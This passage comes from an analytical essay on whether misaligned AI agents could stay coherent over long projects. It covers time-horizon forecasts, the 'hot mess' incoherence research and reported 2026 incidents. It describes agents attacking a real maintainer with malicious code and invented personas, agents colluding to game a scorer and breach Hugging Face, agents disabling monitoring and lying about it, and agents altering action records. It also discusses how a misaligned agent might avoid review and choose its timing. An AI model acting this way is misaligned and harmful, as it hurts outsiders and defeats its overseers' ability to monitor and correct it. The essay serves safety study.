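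A widening gap matters much more. If the messy horizon doubles more slowly than the clean one, the formula has to use the messy horizon's doubling time. The table uses the two rates estimated earlier from OpenAI's records, with the clean horizon still doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on messy work | Time to reach today's clean horizon | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | 18 months | 33-fold |
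| 5 months (growth of OpenAI's 50% horizon) | 25 months | 63-fold |
| 19 months (growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon) | almost 8 years | about 210-fold |

The last row is a poor forecast, because small changes in OpenAI's success rates would greatly change the 80% horizon. But it does show that the disagreement is about whether the gap is growing, which could determine whether the reassurance lasts for a year and a half or for most of a decade. Whether the gap is 20-fold or 60-fold hardly affects anyone's plans.

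OpenAI's figures imply that agents have a 50% time horizon of roughly 2.2 hours on delegated research. Three months of human work is about 500 hours, so agents would need 7.8 more doublings to have an even chance of completing a three-month project of that kind. That would take 28 months if the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and 39 months if it doubles every five. Gaining influence against opposition is messier than delegated research, so agents would presumably take longer to reach the same horizon there.

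All of these figures assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found this to be false between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's scale, where longer tasks are not much harder. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes falls in that range, so if messy research follows the same pattern, the first of the five doublings could come quickly. Growth could also speed up later. In a note for METR, Kwa writes that there is a good argument for this, because an AI as general as a person would arguably have an infinite horizon, but that nobody has much data on how fast growth would speed up. In one prominent forecasting model, changing the parameter for this speed-up can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

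So if the constant-gap objection is right, the second premise holds now but only for a limited time. A 33-fold gap offers some comfort to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent this month, but safeguards designed for the middle of 2028 should not rely on it unless better evidence shows that the gap is widening.

The third premise is the hardest to test, since nearly all the evidence comes from goals that people assigned. Part of the loss would surely carry over to an agent's own goals, because the agent would still face opponents, irreversible mistakes and changing surroundings. The loss from unclear instructions is different, because an agent would not need anyone to clarify its own goals (the next section returns to this).

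### The hot mess theory

In this argument, the agent is less coherent because its surroundings are messy. According to Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, which would be a reason to doubt their coherence even in clean surroundings.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea in 2023 by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed machine learning models, living things, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked higher on average for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The machine learning models were also ranked far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

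The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot whose results are only suggestive. He points out that people may rate a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions. The instructions may have added to the confusion by asking both how well each entity's behaviour fits "a single fixed utility function", meaning one unchanging measure of what it wants, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company that sells advertising, phones and maps fits a single utility function poorly, but it can still carry out a ten-year project.

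A less coherent AI could also be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that how effectively an entity pursues an objective is roughly a product:

Effectiveness ≈ total capability × share of capability applied coherently

An AI with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. If a later model has a capability of 100 and applies only 30% of it coherently, its effectiveness is 30. The later model is less coherent but almost four times as effective. The hot mess theory is therefore reassuring only if coherence falls faster than capability rises, and the survey didn't measure whether it does.

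### Sorting errors into consistent and random ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, several kinds of test:

- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge
- 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified
- questions about the model's own attitudes, for example to being disconnected

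They generally collected at least 30 answers per question from each model, then calculated error incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance.

For the programming problems, this share has a simple meaning that follows from their formulas. Suppose an agent's code passes a certain test in a fraction p of its runs. The error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). So:

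Error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A test's incoherence is 0.9 if the agent passes it nine times in ten, and 0.1 if the agent passes it one time in ten. Over many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent started the problem again.

This makes the measure useful to someone deciding whether to rerun a failed job, but it poorly matches the everyday idea of coherence. An agent that always fails a test gets 0, the most coherent score possible, even if it crashes in one run, forgets the problem in the next and rewrites the wrong file in a third. An agent that fails only once in a hundred runs gets 0.99.

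Errors were less consistent after longer reasoning in every setting. Questions that take more reasoning tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Programming runs with more actions showed the same pattern. These runs were limited to 250 messages and one hour, and runs that reached either limit counted as leaving the problem unsolved. Some of the inconsistency on long jobs may therefore come from runs that were cut short.

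Model size had no such clear effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more, because averaging E answers divides the variance by E.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. In this toy setting, the models learned the correct goal faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

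The researchers' explanation is that random errors pile up over a long run unless something corrects them. Even a small correction at each step can prevent this. If each step pushes an agent off course by a random amount of typical size 1, it will typically be 10 units off after 100 steps and 100 units off after 10,000. If it also removes a tenth of its current error at every step, it will typically stay about 2.3 units off however long it runs. An agent acting in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again. But it can compare several plans before acting and check its position afterwards, and the strongest agents in BACKDROP recovered from unclear errors with hardly any loss.

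### What critics of the measure say

Hägele and colleagues illustrate the accidents they expect from advanced AI with a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, is no guide to how dangerous the model is, since a model can be almost perfectly incoherent and hardly ever err. It also argues that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models' errors were as consistent as smaller models' or more so. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions.

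Another objection to the toy experiment is that the small models missed the target because they lacked skill, not because they were pursuing a different goal. Bias caused by lack of skill has little to do with an AI that has a goal of its own, so the fact that this bias shrinks quickly as models grow is weak evidence that such goals will disappear.

Another dispute is about how hard it is to build a coherent agent. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a vanishingly small share of the ways a system like a language model could behave involve steadily optimising one thing. The critic put this to Claude Opus 4.5, whose reply was that the same is true of writing grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build agents that stay on course for a long time. This seems right, but it shows only that coherent agents are achievable, not what their remaining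 mistakes will look like.

One reader of the critique added that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and a measure that compares separate games would treat this as noise. Another reader called the result about length trivial, because everyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks. But harder tasks could have moved the measure either way. If an agent's pass rate on a test drops from 90% to 50%, for example, it fails more often, but its incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

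One of the researchers conceded in reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are related. An earlier version of the abstract used the term "incoherence", and the current version uses the narrower "error-incoherence".

One reader defended the paper as relevant to a common account of AI risk, in which a model's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a model would competently pursue the wrong goal, and if that goal is fixed, it should go wrong in the same way each time. Inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence against that account, although the reader called this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

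Benchmark results are weaker evidence about an AI that hides its goal. Such an AI would answer test questions correctly as long as that served its purpose, and its few errors would be unintentional, so the measure would classify it as accurate and somewhat random. The paper also makes an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, for example by rewarding it for passing tests when they wanted working software. Hägele and colleagues worry that in these cases consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

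The findings are more informative about harm that accumulates over many separate sessions, because the measure compares separate runs. If a thousand sessions each push some outcome by one unit in a random direction, most of the pushes cancel out and the total is typically about 32 units (the square root of a thousand), compared with 1,000 units if they all push the same way. An AI whose errors vary from run to run would therefore do much less damage over a thousand reviews than one that always misleads readers in the same direction, even if both spoil every review.

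## Why benchmarks may understate the coherence of a misaligned agent

The argument that benchmarks overstate a misaligned agent's coherence assumes that the drop in agents' performance on messy assignments would also occur when they pursue their own goals. But some of that drop comes from working for somebody else. A new employee who bungles a client's vague request may have no trouble organising a complicated holiday for twelve friends, because she knows what she wants, nobody grades the itinerary, and she can choose the week and the town. She also has more time and better tools than a one-hour job test would allow. An AI with a misaligned project might have the same four advantages, and its benchmark scores would then make it look less coherent than it is.

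### An end of its own

Agents in AM-Bench completed far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. An agent pursuing its own goal wouldn't have this problem, because it wouldn't have to work out what somebody else wanted. Agents in AM-Bench also nearly always failed by misjudging their users' unstated limits, but an agent that didn't care about those limits couldn't fail that way. An agent with its own goal might also be harder to divert. Even strong models in BACKDROP often did what one of the user's contacts asked, but such an agent would have less reason to comply.

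But an agent that knows its goal may still know too little about its surroundings. Unclear context hurt agents in AM-Bench almost as much as unclear goals did. An AI that wants more computing power may not know which of a company's accounts can rent servers or who reads the bills, and it can't openly ask. If it needs people to trust it, it still has to guess what they want.

The goal may also be too broad to act on. An agent trying to "gain influence" would have to work out specific steps, and the models that Epoch tested were poor at turning promising research directions into experiments someone could run.

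### Work that nobody has to approve

METR estimates that maintainers would have merged only about half of the agents' passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified. But an agent writing a program for its own use doesn't need a maintainer's approval. If the program works, duplicate functions do no harm, at least until the agent has to change them.

This could make a large difference on work with many requirements. An agent with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements will meet all ten about 1% of the time. If only three of them matter for the agent's own purpose, and the other seven concern things such as layout and house style, it gets what it needs about 27% of the time. For work that nobody inspects, time horizons based on automatic tests may therefore be a better guide than the much lower acceptance rates.

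However, large projects have informal reviewers, such as colleagues who notice odd requests and security staff who read logs. The most serious attack in the UK incident described below failed partly because a programmer reviewed the agent's code and rejected it.

An agent that avoids review doesn't have to satisfy reviewers, but it also loses their help in catching real mistakes. GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own setup for a research finding, and Epoch's staff noticed. In a secret project, nobody would have told Astra, and it might have built its next step on the error.

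### Picking the moment and the method

A benchmark sets the task, the tools and the starting time. An agent with its own project might choose a route that suits it and wait for a week when few people are watching.

An agent's choice of route to its goal could matter a lot, because agents' abilities are uneven. On METR's tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third. Suppose an agent with that record has five unrelated ways to reach its goal, each also around two hours long. Its average success rate on such tasks is only around 50%, but the chance that at least one of the five is a kind of task it always completes is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

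This helps only if the agent can tell which route is reliable. An agent that picks at random will do no better than its average. Agents in BACKDROP claimed success in most of their failed runs, which doesn't suggest much insight into their own results, though some may have known they had failed.

Trying one route after another would work in a test, but in a secret project every failure could alert someone. The routes may also share a weak point, for example if they all depend on judging whether a particular person is suspicious. And waiting is risky for an AI, because its developers may replace it in the meantime.

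### More time, more money and better tools

Tests limit how many tokens and turns an agent can use, and sometimes the limit affects the result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how often eight models attacked outsiders. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its million-token context window in 153 of 200 runs, before it had used all its turns. The test didn't let models summarise old work to make room, as agents on long jobs usually do. The researchers think Opus 4.8 might have attacked more often in a longer test.

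The harness can have a similar effect, as it did in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, where agents lacked much of the software they needed. An agent outside a test might have weeks to finish a task, a better system for keeping notes, or hundreds of copies of itself to share the work.

Extra resources help most when an agent fails because it runs out of them. They help less when it makes the same mistake every time, as agents in BACKDROP seemed to do on many tasks.

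A misaligned agent might also have fewer resources than a tested one. A benchmark's developers pay for the computing and adjust the harness until the agent works well. An agent with a secret project would have to use a harness that someone else chose and that probably records its actions. Three researchers who investigated the incident at OpenAI described below used about $400,000 worth of AI services in six days. An agent that used as much without permission would run up a large bill that someone might question, unless it could divert a budget it already had.

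All four arguments assume that models try their best on tests, but a model might not show its full ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis, that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### Three days in a UK test

Incidents in real systems offer a different kind of evidence, because the agents chose their own methods. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*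 (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

The agents were trying to solve the exercise. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to do this through a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent in the exercise also left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

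All the unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. But some agents took unauthorised actions even when they had the instructions they needed. The maintainer refused the code, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

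Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the attack in a simulation. They stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to its summary of its earlier work, each implying or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When all 16 were included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it about this separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

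The researchers also asked models whether the maintainer was real and counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

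Motivated reasoning could make an agent more persistent, even though it is bad judgement. An agent that weighs evidence fairly may drop a project because of something it learns on the second day, while one that explains away every such discovery will carry on. A defect in an agent's reasoning can therefore help to keep its actions directed at one goal.

The simulated exercises with eight models show that the attack was not an isolated case. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs in which it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning.

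| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
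| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low score gives limited reassurance if practical obstacles stopped the model, because a more capable version might overcome them. Other rows are hard to interpret because the models suspected that the scenario wasn't real. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were made up, so it might behave differently in a real system. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

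### Five days at OpenAI

The other major incident that month involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

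METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible because they required exploiting a flaw that nobody could exploit. These agents shared the aim of making the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

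The agents began using the main message board on the evening of 8 July. Within four hours, by Greenblatt's account, they had a cheat that worked for every task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent the following days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

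The agents were quite coherent as a group. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so the others could learn from the results. METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

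Much of this coherence depended on the message board rather than on any one agent's memory. When a technical reset returned an agent to an earlier state, it and everyone else could still read its messages. This gives some support to Cotra's suggestion that cheap, patient agents might sustain large projects by keeping thorough records, and nobody had organised these agents to do so.

This is the best available example of a benchmark failing to measure an agent's coherence. On ExploitGym, an agent that never submits an answer to an impossible task scores zero, the same as an agent that gives up in the first minute. The score would not reflect three days spent coordinating other agents. The agents also diverted an existing budget, the money OpenAI was spending on their runs.

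The same episode also shows bad judgement. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents found the answer, so the simple cheat from the first evening would have worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and by 13 July they still had no general way to do it. METR finds it hard to say how much their coordination helped them and how much it distracted them.

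### OpenAI's other published cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). In the case that drew the strongest political reaction, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

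The Medicare breach shows that an agent's actions can reach sensitive public systems, but a breach alone is weak evidence of long-term coherence. The government learned of it three months later, and that delay doesn't measure how long the agent kept trying.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two later cases. The agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Weakened monitoring would be useful to an agent with almost any secret goal, but an agent might also take the same action because monitoring was in the way of its assignment.

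Agents also overstep in ordinary use. According to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an Australian user asked an agent for a place in an early-morning gym class, and the agent hacked the gym's system and removed someone else's booking. Security expert Bruce Schneier calls such behaviour "genie-like", because the agent grants the wish in a way the user didn't expect. This behaviour requires very little coherence, since it can occur within one small task.

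### Over-persistence or an unwanted goal

The UK case was not quite a misaligned project, because AISI did want the agents to solve the exercise. It objected to the means.

The replays support this reading. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs despite sixteen statements about who the maintainer was, but in only 3 of 25 when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack. An agent with its own reasons for attacking the maintainer would presumably be less affected by such an instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues also think Mythos 5's motivated reasoning probably served the assigned task, although they say this is difficult to analyse. Their evidence comes largely from what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

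Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar preliminary diagnosis of the UK incident and three others. It attributes them to motivated reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm on the real internet for the narrow goal of solving a test.

The Hugging Face attack is closer to a misaligned project. OpenAI wanted agents to exploit particular flaws, but these agents wanted a passing score without doing so. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Still, their goal grew out of the assignment, because without a scorer they would have had nothing to fool.

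An experiment by Anthropic suggests how training could turn persistence at single tasks into a more general goal. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and the public models that Anthropic tested all misbehaved less. A model like this pursues high scores on whatever it does, a goal its developers don't want, even though in each session it appears to be working hard on its assignment.

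### Whether the difference matters for harm

It would have made no difference to the maintainer in the UK case why the agent wanted its code accepted, because the code would have done the same damage. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a shorter account from UK AISI, notes that the problem matters beyond testing because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

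An agent that is only over-persistent has no reason to continue once it has finished the task or its user cancels it, and a clear prohibition will often stop it. An agent with a goal of its own might treat the prohibition as one more obstacle and wait for a better moment. Better instructions and solvable tasks should therefore prevent much of the harm from over-persistence, but they would do less to stop an agent with its own goal. They may not be enough for over-persistence either, since the agent continued despite the prohibition in 3 of the 25 replays.

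An over-persistent agent could also cause long-lasting harm without a long-lasting secret goal. A company that assigns an agent a six-month project gives it a goal, a budget, a good harness and a legitimate reason to keep records, and nobody will find its continued activity suspicious. If the agent will deceive people whenever it gets stuck, the company has supplied much of the coherence that a misaligned agent would otherwise have to maintain in secret.

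After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

### Which attempts become incidents

Published incidents are a biased sample of what agents try. If an agent considers attacking an outsider but gives up after meeting one obstacle, there is little to report. In the simulated exercises, all eight models frequently looked into an outside target, but half of them tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. Anyone who read only about the successful deliveries would think these agents much more determined than they usually are.

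The rate of incidents also depends heavily on which transcripts and which actions one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, and nothing else as severe. That is a rate of one in 120 million, but few of those transcripts involved both a hacking task and a way onto the internet. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts where Anthropic thought both conditions might hold had found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs, though many of those actions were less serious than a break-in.

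Selection can also hide successes, because an agent that conceals its actions well might never appear in a list of incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident, which dates from January, only in August, after the earlier search had missed it. METR found altered records of actions in about 7% of the runs it examined. All the examples it noticed were small tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed more sophisticated ones. Companies and testers are now searching more thoroughly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI rechecked about 40,000 old transcripts, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving several developers' agents.

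The incidents were also short. A three-month project would last about 18 times as long as the five days that METR studied at OpenAI, and 30 times as long as the three days in the UK. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. METR's investigation did not cover either period. Agents could have used the message boards for one continuing project over two months, or many groups could have each started from nothing because they met the same kind of problem. Only a continuing project would require anything like the coherence needed to gain influence over several months while people who knew about the attempt were trying to stop it.
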